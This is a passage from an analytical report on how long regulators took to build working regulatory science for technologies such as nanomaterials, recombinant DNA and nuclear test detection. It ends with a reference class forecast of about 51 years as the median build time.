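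A gram of particles 2,000 nanometres wide, made of a material four times as dense as water, has a surface of about 0.75 square metres. If the particles are 20 nanometres wide, the gram has a surface of 75 square metres and contains a million times as many particles. Two workers who inhale the same mass could therefore receive very different doses.

Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues report in *25 years of research and regulation* (2025) that scientists have not settled on a replacement for mass. Candidates include the number of particles, their total surface area, and the surface area of those that land on cells. Smaller particles are sometimes, but not always, more toxic than larger ones of the same substance, so no simple conversion from mass will work for every material.

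The dose that researchers put into a test may also differ from the dose that reaches the cells, because particles clump together, sink, dissolve or pick up a coating of proteins. Some particles cross from the lungs into the blood, so the damage may appear in an organ far from where they entered.

In 2011 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended workplace limits for titanium dioxide, a white pigment, of 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre of air for ordinary fine particles and 0.3 for nanoscale ones. This was a practical compromise, because inspectors can still weigh the dust and the separate limits take particle size into account. But toxicologists had to study the material in detail to set these limits, and manufacturers can make many versions of a substance with different sizes, shapes and coatings.

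Authorities also disagree about what a nanomaterial is. The European Union recommends treating a material as nano if at least half of its particles, by number, are in the nanoscale range. A powder with equal numbers of 50- and 500-nanometre particles would qualify, although the smaller particles make up only 0.1 per cent of its mass. Some other countries also require the material to have unusual properties. The US Environmental Protection Agency decided not to define the term.

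#### The estimate of 34 to 53 years

*The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation* (Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar, 2009) estimated the cost of testing the nanomaterials already in use in the United States. Testing would cost $249 million if most were safe and needed only simple screening. If every one needed long-term tests on living animals, it would cost $1.18 billion and take 34 to 53 years.

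The researchers collected data on 329 American nanotechnology firms and took the price of each test from the EU's chemicals law, REACH. Nanowerk's *Calculating the costs of testing for nanotechnology risks* (2009) notes that they had to use hypothetical spending amounts because companies did not publish what they spent on nanomaterials or on investigating their hazards. Dividing $1.18 billion by the two time estimates gives spending of about $22 million to $35 million a year.

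The estimate therefore depends more on budgets than on how long the science takes. At the same spending, the $249 million programme would take only seven to 11 years. The US government's nanotechnology programme had a research budget of $1.78 billion in 2010, and *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products* reports that about 5 per cent went to health and safety. That is $89 million a year, which would have covered the full $1.18 billion of tests in 13 years if the government had spent it all on them.

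The researchers proposed using existing information to decide which materials needed the most rigorous tests, as REACH does, rather than testing everything. An intermediate approach that still took the risks seriously would cut the total cost by about 40 per cent, according to Technology Law Source's *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation* (2009). If the time fell in proportion, testing would take roughly 20 to 32 years.

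Two assumptions made the estimate too optimistic. It covered only the materials that existed in 2009, but companies kept introducing new ones, in many cases faster than anyone could complete the long-term studies that REACH calls for. It also used the prices of standard chemical tests, on the assumption that these tests would give reliable results for particles, which hardly anyone had checked at the time.

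#### Tests finished and unfinished

Checking and adapting those tests is mainly the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose guidelines let countries accept each other's safety data. It set up a working party on nanomaterials in 2006 and organised tests of 11 kinds. The first guideline written for nanomaterials appeared 11 years later. By July 2025 the main ones stood as follows:

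| What the test measures | State |
|---|---|
| Whether particles stay dispersed in water like that in the environment | Finished in 2017 |
| Harm from inhaling particles for 28 or 90 days | Existing tests revised in 2018 |
| Surface area for a given volume | Finished in 2022 |
| Particle size | Finished in 2023 |
| Tendency to repel water | Finished in 2023 |
| How fast particles dissolve | In progress |
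| How much dust a powder gives off | In progress |
| Where particles go in the body | In progress |

The finished guidelines are mostly for describing the particles. They help an authority decide whether a powder counts as a nanomaterial, but apart from the inhalation tests they are little help in determining whether it is harmful. Even measurements of particle size can differ between instruments, and a guideline can't entirely remove that difference.

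A lack of legal power is a smaller problem. REACH already obliges companies in the EU to report the shape, surface area and surface treatment of their nanomaterials, but regulators often cannot compare this information with an agreed limit.

Unlike steamboats, nanomaterials have not caused a disaster that forced legislators to act. This could mean that most are fairly safe, or that their harms take decades to appear. After about 26 years of widespread use, regulators still lack a common measure of dose, so building the regulatory science for nanomaterials will take longer than that. An average build time that leaves them out will therefore be too short.

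## Faster cases: recombinant DNA and nuclear test detection

American biologists had national safety rules for recombinant DNA about three years after the first experiments that worried them, but they wrote those rules before anyone had measured the hazard. Seismologists needed about ten years to find a reliable way to tell a large underground nuclear test from an earthquake, but the test-ban treaty they now help monitor compliance with is still not in force.

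| Milestone | Recombinant DNA (US) | Nuclear test detection |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 1973 | 1945 (underground, 1957) |
| Recognised harm | 1973, as a conjecture | 1954, from fallout |
| Agreed measure | 1976, for containment only | Late 1960s |
| Acceptance criterion | 1976 | 1996 (no nuclear explosions at all) |
| Binding power | 1976, over federally funded work | None yet |
| Working system | 1977, in Cambridge, Massachusetts | Monitoring since about 2000, without legal force |

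### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. An enzyme cuts open a small loop of bacterial DNA, called a plasmid, and a piece of foreign DNA sticks to the cut ends. Researchers put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece whenever it divides. Talbot notes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that researchers usually add one gene or less to a cell that already has thousands.

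Concern about recombinant DNA began with a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. In 1971 he was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the *E. coli* step. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote its rules for this research, recounts the history in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

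By early 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work at a conference in June. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and *Science* printed their letter in September. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses.

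About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Most were molecular biologists, and few had much experience with dangerous germs. When a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics asked one panel who had handled organisms that cause them, its members admitted that they had probably all had too little practice. On the last morning the meeting approved a provisional statement, with four or five votes against. A new NIH committee adopted it the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

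The final *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, sorted experiments into four levels of risk and called for safeguards to match. It acknowledged that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

### Barriers matched to guesses

The NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions. The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment kept the bacteria in the laboratory:

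- P1 was the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for some of the work.
- P3 also kept the air pressure in the laboratory low, so that air flowed inwards.
- P4 confined all the work to airtight cabinets, which researchers reached into through gloves.

Biological containment meant using bacteria that would survive poorly if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the plasmid and show in laboratory tests that the inserted DNA would hardly ever survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests in animals.

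Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out which levels went with which experiments. These are some of the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, which used a mixture of fragments from all of an organism's DNA:

| Source of the foreign DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P4 (or P3 with EK3) | EK2 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 | EK2 |
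| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |

The committee reasoned that primate tissue was the most likely to contain viruses that infect people. It allowed lower containment for DNA from embryos because they are less likely than adults to carry viruses. Researchers who could purify a fragment to 99 per cent and show that it held no harmful genes could lower containment by one step. Bird DNA, for example, would then need either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including those with genes for the most potent toxins or DNA from the most dangerous germs.

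All this had the form of acceptance criteria, but Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, describes the hazards and the estimates of them as "conjectural and speculative". Nobody had data showing that a bird gene was more dangerous than a frog gene. Independent laboratories could measure and repeat only how well the weakened bacteria survived, which is a measure of containment, not harm.

The biologists could also build on existing safety methods. Microbiologists had spent decades developing cabinets, airlocks and working habits for handling germs known to cause disease, and the guidelines borrowed a government ranking of those germs by hazard. Adapting these methods to a new technology took three years, and inventing them would have taken longer.

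### Evidence after the rules

Much of the evidence on the hazard came later. In British experiments published in 1975, volunteers swallowed K-12, and the bacteria soon disappeared from their guts. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease.

NIH researchers then tested something close to a worst case. They inserted the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened K-12, and gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or by injection. None of the mice became infected. Some other preparations, containing two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, did infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. The researchers published these results in 1979.

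The lack of accidents was weaker evidence at first. By late 1977 scientists had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA and reported no harm. If each had a chance p of causing visible harm, the probability of 250 without any would be (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls below 5 per cent only when p is above about 1.2 per cent. The record therefore ruled out only a chance of harm above about 1 in 80 per investigation, and it could not rule out a cancer that takes 20 years to appear. By 1983, Talbot reports, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, still with no demonstrated hazard.

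The NIH began relaxing its rules before most of this happened. In December 1978 it lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. Four months later, in April 1979, it published its first plan for a programme of risk experiments. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), the NIH lowered the physical containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used, in January 1980 and exempted research with K-12 in July 1981.

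David Baltimore, who had helped call for the 1974 pause, proposed in 1981 to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The NIH's committee chose a milder revision by 17 votes to 3, so the guidelines stayed compulsory for institutions that took NIH money.

There is reason for some suspicion, because scientists who wanted fewer restrictions were among those judging the evidence and companies were eager to use the new methods. But the Falmouth consensus came from people who studied infections professionally, and the polyoma experiment could easily have produced the opposite result. The evidence was strong for K-12 and weaker for other bacteria and for animal viruses.

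### Who the guidelines did not bind

The NIH could enforce its guidelines only by withholding money. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they paid for, but a company that used its own money could ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of which would have closed this gap. None reached the floor of either house, and some of the scientists who had called for the pause lobbied against legislation. From 1980 the NIH let companies register their safety committees voluntarily, and 51 had done so by 1983. A company that made insulin in bacteria still needed the FDA's approval to sell it.

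Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the NIH. In 1976 its city council asked for a halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of citizens studied the question. The board's members included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended the NIH's rules with some additions. The council made these law in February 1977. Aidinoff and Kaiser report in *We've Been Here Before* that the board asked for a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which the NIH did not require. They argue that historians and policymakers give Asilomar too much credit for what was a much larger public process.

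By the definitions used here, Cambridge is the best candidate for the first working system. Four years after Boyer and Cohen's experiment, it had legal power, written criteria and inspectors independent of the agency that funded the scientists. Nationally, the NIH funded the research and also regulated it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear energy.

The 1976 guidelines were mainly a precaution. The committee set containment high because it knew so little, and planned to lower it as evidence came in. This was a reasonable way to begin, but the process was quick partly because the main hazard turned out not to exist. If one foreign gene in ten thousand had made E. coli K-12 dangerous, the NIH would have had to find out which genes did so, in what dose and after what delay, and that could have taken as long as the equivalent work on radiation.

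### The Geneva experts and the earthquake problem

Nuclear tests in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect. Underground tests, which the United States began to contain completely in 1957, usually leave only a tremor for other countries to detect. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study whether they could police a test ban. They proposed a worldwide network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, and concluded that it could identify most underground explosions down to five kilotons (the energy of 5,000 tons of TNT).

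The experts had data from only one contained underground explosion. When the United States set off more that October, the signals were weaker than they had expected, so a five-kiloton test would resemble smaller earthquakes, which are much more common. The world has about 1,300 earthquakes a year between magnitudes 5 and 6, and 13,000 between 4 and 5. A method that mistook 1 per cent of them for explosions would produce 13 false alarms a year in the first group and 130 in the second.

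Soviet scientists disputed the new data. By 1959, according to *Seismograph diplomacy*, political aims were clearly influencing the scientific arguments of both sides. American physicists had also calculated that a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity.

The dispute shaped the 1963 test ban treaty. The United States wanted to send inspectors to settle doubtful cases. By early 1963 it wanted at least seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

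### Vela Uniform

Before 1960, spending on seismology was about $0.7 million a year. According to Tripathy-Lang and Bohon's *Global seismographic networks part I*, a panel advising President Eisenhower recommended $18 million a year. In September 1959 the Defense Department started the Vela research programme, whose seismic part was Vela Uniform. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or nearly $20 million a year, about 28 times the earlier rate.

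Much of the money bought instruments. Existing stations used many kinds of seismograph, so their readings were hard to compare. The programme gave stations identical, calibrated seismographs, installing the first in 1961 and equipping 75 stations by 1964. The United States presented the network to the host countries as a contribution to basic seismology and did not tell them its full surveillance purpose. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* puts the network's peak at about 115 stations in the early 1970s, spread over most of the non-communist world.

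The Defense Department's budget for seismic research and arrays, unadjusted for inflation, fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979 before partly recovering in the 1980s. By then the network had produced the records seismologists needed to compare explosions with earthquakes.

### Body waves and surface waves

An explosion pushes the rock outwards in all directions for a fraction of a second. An earthquake slides two blocks of rock past each other along a fault, usually over a larger area and a longer time. Both send short, sharp waves through the Earth's interior, which seismologists use to calculate the body-wave magnitude, mb. An earthquake also produces much stronger slow waves along the surface than an explosion does, and these give the surface-wave magnitude, Ms. An event with a high mb and a low Ms is therefore probably an explosion.

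The centre that now analyses data for the test ban treaty has used this dividing line:

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.20

At an mb of 5.0, the line is at an Ms of 4.05 (6.25 − 2.20). An event with an Ms of 4.8 is above the line and looks like an earthquake, while one with an Ms of 3.6 is below it and remains suspicious. Magnitudes are logarithmic, so the difference of 1.2 means that the first event's surface waves are about 16 times as large.

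By the late 1960s seismologists had enough data to trust the comparison for explosions of some tens of kilotons in hard rock. This gave them an agreed measure about ten years after the Geneva conference. It worked less well for small explosions, because their surface waves disappear in the background noise. The Vela instruments were designed to pick up such waves, but small events were still a high research priority for the US Air Force's programme in the 1990s.

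North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, shows how hard it can be to distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake by comparing mb and Ms. The test had an mb of 4.1 and an Ms of about 2.94. At that mb, the line separating explosions from earthquakes was at an Ms of 2.925, so the test fell just on the earthquake side. A line seismologists proposed later, Ms = mb − 0.64, is at 3.46 for the same mb and puts the test clearly among the explosions. Seismologists had other evidence in 2006, including strong compression waves and weak shear waves at nearby stations, and North Korea had announced the test.

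### A monitoring system ahead of its treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. Without waiting for a treaty, the group ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, with a prototype data centre that had grown out of an American one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had first negotiated over a complete ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s, but talks on the present treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, began only in 1994. By the time it opened for signature in September 1996, the experts had tested most of the seismic system that it required.

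The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and about nine-tenths of them are now in operation. Of the stations, 170 are seismic. The rest listen for sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Engineers designed the system to detect an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, if nobody tries to hide it. For a test in hard rock, magnitude depends on the yield Y in kilotons roughly as follows:

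mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A one-kiloton explosion gives a seismic magnitude of about 4.5, or nearer 4 in weaker rock. In a 1966 experiment in Mississippi, a salt cavity muffled the signal to about one-seventieth of its normal strength, which lowers the magnitude by about 1.85. A one-kiloton test muffled this well would register at about 2.6. Many stations could still record it if they were close enough, but it would be one of a very large number of small tremors.

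The system has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, from 2006 to 2017. In 2006 it was little more than half built, yet more than 20 of its seismic stations recorded an explosion of less than a kiloton. The largest test, in September 2017, had an mb of 6.1, which by the formula is about 160 kilotons. (Other estimates range from about 100 to 250, partly because the depth and the rock are uncertain.)

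Seismic waves cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion would produce similar waves. Radioactive xenon can provide that evidence. A Canadian station picked up traces about two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, but no station found any that matched its 2009 test. After the February 2013 test, a Japanese station did not detect xenon until 55 days later. A well-sealed test may release no xenon, in which case only an on-site inspection could prove that the explosion was nuclear.

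The treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force, which requires 44 named countries to ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Seismologists had a measure about ten years after the Geneva conference of 1958, and governments had agreed on a criterion after 38 years, but after 68 years no international body has the power to inspect a suspected test site.

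Politics explains most, but not all, of the difference. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and no network can verify a limit of zero. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that another country could cheat with very small or muffled tests. Supporters replied that such tests would have limited military use and that a state could never be sure of hiding a series of them. Better seismometers would narrow this disagreement, but someone would still have to decide how large a hidden test must be to matter. Seismologists can, however, take their measurements without the suspected government's permission, which inspectors of nuclear material need.

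## How long the nine cases took

The nine technologies took a median of about 51 years to go from first use to a working system. The fastest took four years, and the slowest still has no working system after 81. The table below lists dates from the case histories. The table and the calculations based on it are original to this report, and another reader could reasonably choose different dates.

| Case | First use | Recognised harm | Agreed measure | Acceptance criterion | Binding power | Working system | Build time (years) |
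|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation protection | 1896 | 1896 | 1928 | 1934 | 1946 | 1957 | 61 |
| Drug trials (US) | 1906 | 1906 | 1948 | 1970 | 1938 | 1970 | 64 |
| Aircraft certification (US) | 1903 | 1908 | 1926 | 1927 | 1926 | 1927 | 24 |
| Nuclear safeguards | 1945 | 1945 | 1971 | 1980 | 1970 | 1980 | 35 |
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1807 | 1816 | 1852 | 1852 | 1838 | 1852 | 45 |
| Reactor accident risk (US) | 1944 | 1957 | 1975 | 1986 | 1954 | 1995 | 51 |
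| Nanomaterials | 2000 | 1995 | None yet | None yet | 2006 | None yet | 26 so far |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1973 | 1973 | 1976 | 1976 | 1976 | 1977 | 4 |
| Nuclear test detection | 1945 | 1954 | 1968 | 1996 | None yet | None yet | 81 so far |

Some of these years are approximate. For nanomaterials, 1995 means "the 1990s" and 2000 means "about 2000". For test detection, 1968 means "the late 1960s". In the safeguards row, 1980 means "about 1980" both times it appears.

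Other entries required judgment. Medicines are ancient, so the count for drugs starts with the first federal law, by which time people already knew that bad medicines did harm. Binding power over drugs dates from the 1938 safety law rather than the 1962 effectiveness law. American engineers were already testing wings by piling sandbags on them when Congress passed the 1926 law, so 1926 is the latest reasonable date for that measure. For nuclear safeguards, the measure is the material accounting in the 1971 model agreement, and the criterion is the significant quantities and time limits that inspectors were using by about 1980.

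### Counting the unfinished cases

Nanomaterials and test detection have no build time yet. The median of the other seven is 45 years, but leaving out the two unfinished cases discards the knowledge that both have already taken a long time. Medical statisticians face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it:

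- Recombinant DNA finishes after 4 years and aircraft after 24, which leaves seven of the nine cases, or 78 per cent, unfinished.
- Nanomaterials leave the calculation at 26 years, because nobody knows what happens to them next. Six cases remain.
- Safeguards finish at 35 years. That is one of the six, so the unfinished share falls by a sixth, to 65 per cent.
- Boilers finish at 45 years, which cuts the share by a fifth, to 52 per cent.
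- Reactor risk finishes at 51 years, which cuts it by a quarter, to 39 per cent.

The share first drops below half at 51 years, so that is the median. The same method gives the other medians:

| Milestone | Median years from first use | Range | Median years from recognised harm | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised harm | 0 | −5 to 13 | – | – |
| Agreed measure | 31 | 3 to 45 | 26 | 3 to 42 |
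| Acceptance criterion | 42 | 3 to 64 | 36 | 3 to 64 |
| Binding power | 25 | 3 to over 81 | 22 | −3 to over 72 |
| Working system | 51 | 4 to over 81 | 38 | 4 to over 72 |

(A negative number means that the milestone came before the clock started. The ranges for the measure and the criterion cover only the eight cases that have them.)

Measuring from when harm was recognised shortens the median build time by 13 years, because people usually noticed or predicted the danger early. In six of the nine cases, legal power came before a criterion for using it. Subtracting one median from another does not give the length of a stage, because each median may come from a different case.

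### How far the answer moves

Changing the disputed dates gives these median build times:

| Change | Finished cases only | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 51 |
| Drug clock starts in 1938 | 35 | 45 |
| Safeguards end in 1971, with the model agreement | 45 | 51 |
| Safeguards end in 1997, with the Additional Protocol | 51 | 52 |
| Any one case left out | 40 to 48 | 45 to 51 |
| Regulator must not also promote the technology | 58 | 78 |

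Most of these changes make little difference. The two end points for safeguards are 26 years apart, but choosing one over the other changes the overall median by only one year, because a median depends more on the order of the cases than on their exact values. An average would be less stable. Leaving out recombinant DNA, for example, raises the average of the finished cases from 41 years to 47.

The definition of an independent regulator matters more than any single date in the table. Under the last row's definition, the period for radiation protection ends in 1974 and the one for aircraft certification in 1996, while safeguards count as unfinished because the IAEA still promotes nuclear energy.

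### Forecasting from past cases

Using a table like this to predict a new case is called reference class forecasting. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the plot of a new novel, and distributional information is about the results of similar cases, such as how many copies novels usually sell. They found that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

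People tend to underestimate how long a project will take, which Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. People who plan a building think through its construction step by step and conclude that it will be ready on time. A strike, a late delivery or bad weather may each be unlikely, but the chance that at least one of them happens can be high. If ten independent problems each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a delay, the chance of finishing on time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky advised planners to ask instead how long such projects usually take.

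Kahneman learned this from a project he worked on. He was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

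The story comes from Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), which also reports on much larger samples of transport projects. On average, railways cost 45 per cent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34 per cent more, and roads 20 per cent more. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that poor data can't be the main reason, because honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and would shrink as methods improved. He blames optimism and planners who deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved. These figures measure money rather than time, so they support the general method but don't show how long regulatory science takes.

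His version of the method has three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find the distribution of their results.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution.

Kahneman and Tversky had also proposed a correction for the last step, because forecasters tend to trust their impression of a case too much. They recommended moving the forecaster's guess towards the class average, and moving it further the worse such guesses have been at predicting results. In symbols:

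forecast = class average + r × (guess − class average)

Here r is 0 if the guesses are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose specialists expect regulators to master a new technology in 15 years, and r is 0.3. Using the median of 51 years instead of the average, the forecast is 51 + 0.3 × (15 − 51), or about 40 years. Nobody has a record of how accurate such guesses have been, so r should probably be small.

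There is some evidence that looking at other cases helps. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students expected on average to do better than 84 per cent of their fellow students. A second group, who first answered questions about their own and other students' entrance scores, had expectations that were 20 per cent lower but still overconfident. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their full procedure.

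### What nine cases can support

Suppose that a new technology is the same sort of case as the nine in the table, with nothing to suggest that it will be faster or slower. If all ten build times were eventually put in order, the new one would be equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has a one in ten chance of being the shortest and a one in ten chance of being the longest. This gives the following forecasts without any assumption about the shape of the distribution:

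| Build time of a new technology | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 4 years | 10 per cent |
| Under 24 years | 20 per cent |
| Between 24 years and a limit of at least 64 | 60 per cent |
| Between 4 years and a limit of at least 81 | 80 per cent |

The upper limits are uncertain because two cases are unfinished. The 80 per cent range is the widest that nine cases can give, since it already runs from the shortest case to the longest. A 90 per cent range would need at least 19 cases, so that the chance of a new case falling outside the range was no more than one in 20 at each end.

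The median is only slightly better established than the range for a single new case. If the nine were a random sample, each would have an even chance of lying above the true median. The chance that at most one of them lay on one side or the other would be 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or about 4 per cent. So with 96 per cent confidence, the true median would lie between the second shortest build time, 24 years, and the second longest, at least 64 years.

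About 50 years is therefore a reasonable central guess for a technology about which nothing else is known, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a schedule.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

#### Missing technologies

The table probably has too few technologies that never acquired a working system. If it left out three that still had none after 80 years, adding them would raise the median from 51 years to 61. But historians also neglect hazards that people dealt with quickly and quietly. Adding three technologies that took five years each instead would lower the median to 35.

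The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, although the first kind of omission is probably more serious. A researcher could reduce the bias by starting from a list compiled for another purpose, such as the industries in an old census, and dating every hazardous one. This would be slow. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding past projects with valid data as the hardest and most time-consuming part of the method, even for railways and roads, whose builders keep accounts.

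#### Unfinished cases

The Kaplan–Meier method removes some of the bias from unfinished cases, but it assumes that they will finish at the same rate as the others. This is doubtful for test detection because governments may never ratify the treaty it is waiting for, just as 40 per cent of the curriculum teams never finished. The method also cannot give the longest build times, because the longest case in the table has no end date. The remedy is to state the median along with the share still unfinished, which is about 13 per cent after 64 years but rests on a single case.

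#### Borrowed methods

The forecasts above treat the cases as independent, but their regulators learned from one another. Reactor analysts took fault trees from missile engineers, and the NIH took its containment rules from laboratories that handled dangerous germs. Safeguards, reactor safety and test detection grew out of nuclear energy and weapons, and often involved the same governments and agencies. Radiation protection is older, but in the United States its legal powers came from the atomic energy laws. A delay caused by the Cold War could therefore appear in the table more than once.

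Statisticians estimate the effect with a formula for the effective number of cases:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two cases. With nine cases and a modest ρ of 0.2, the effective number of independent cases is 9/2.6, or about 3.5. Nine cases are too few to measure ρ, but the four with nuclear links can be compared with the other five to see whether they distort the result. Their median is about 56 years, compared with 45 for the others, a small difference given the spread within each group.

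A later technology may also need less time than an earlier one, because its regulators have more to borrow. The table gives only weak support for this. Recombinant DNA came late and took little time, but nanomaterials came even later and have already taken more than six times as long.

#### Uncertain end points

A working system has no single start date, and even the earlier milestones can be dated in several ways. The table gives 1934 for the first radiation criterion because an international committee set a limit in roentgens that year. Lambert points out that the German Radiological Society had already published protection rules in 1913. No agreed unit of dose existed for those rules to use, but a historian could reasonably count them as a criterion, which would make the date 21 years earlier.

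The best safeguard is for two people to date the same cases separately, using written definitions, and publish their disagreements. Nobody has done this for the nine cases. It would show how much of the spread depends on who dated the cases, though it would not settle how independent a regulator has to be.

#### Several possible classes

Every new technology belongs to several classes at once. A genetically modified bacterium intended as a medicine falls under both recombinant DNA, for which regulatory science took four years to build, and drugs, for which it took 64. The build times don't indicate which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It affects probabilities in general, because the chance of an event depends on what else one takes as given. On this view, nobody can put a number on how long regulatory science for a new technology will take to build without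 first choosing a class.

More data would not remove the difficulty. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* calls the choice of class a matter of "both art and science". *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* reports that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone, such as an insurer, makes predictions about many individuals at once. The same tools cannot solve it for a prediction about a single individual, such as a forecast for one new technology.

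Flyvbjerg accepts that unfamiliar technologies are harder to place and that the method can miss results outside all past experience. He thinks it works best for projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology, such as a city's first tram line. Regulatory science for a new hazard seldom fits that description. It more closely resembles the search for an effective cure for leukaemia, whose timing Kahneman and Tversky gave as an example of an "essentially unique" question.

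They suggested that forecasters could sometimes avoid this problem by predicting a different quantity. The costs of two development projects may not be comparable, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets might be. The equivalent here would be the ratio of the time regulators took to the time they had promised. Programme 93+2, the IAEA's reform after the discovery of Iraq's secret work, was supposed to take two years and took four. Few of the other regulators promised a date, so there is too little data to use this ratio.

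Forecasters can calculate and publish the range for each of several plausible classes. The choice of class hardly matters if the ranges agree, but if they differ as much as 4 and 64 years, the forecaster has to explain which resemblance is more important, and readers can judge the explanation.

### Early warnings and late action

The best-known collection of similar histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers 14 hazards. For each of them, the agency asked a specialist for the date of the first credible scientific warning and for the main things that authorities did, or failed to do, afterwards. A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning and many others. Subtracting some of the dates in the two volumes gives these delays:

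| Hazard | Early warning | Action | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs (gases that damage the ozone layer) | 1974 | US ban on their use in aerosols, 1977 | 3 |
| CFCs | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
| Cholera from a London pump | 1849 | Removal of the pump handle, 1854 | 5 |
| Mercury poisoning at Minamata, Japan | 1956 | Factory stopped using the process, 1968 | 12 |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | Start of the phase-out, 1970s | At least 45 |
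| Radiation (UK) | 1896 | First legal regulations, 1961 | 65 |
| Asbestos (UK) | 1898 | Decision to ban white asbestos, 1998 | 100 |

The agency's delays vary about as widely as the nine build times, and the figure for radiation is almost the same in both tables. But the tables measure different things, because the agency's delays end when somebody acts, whether or not the action is based on regulatory science.

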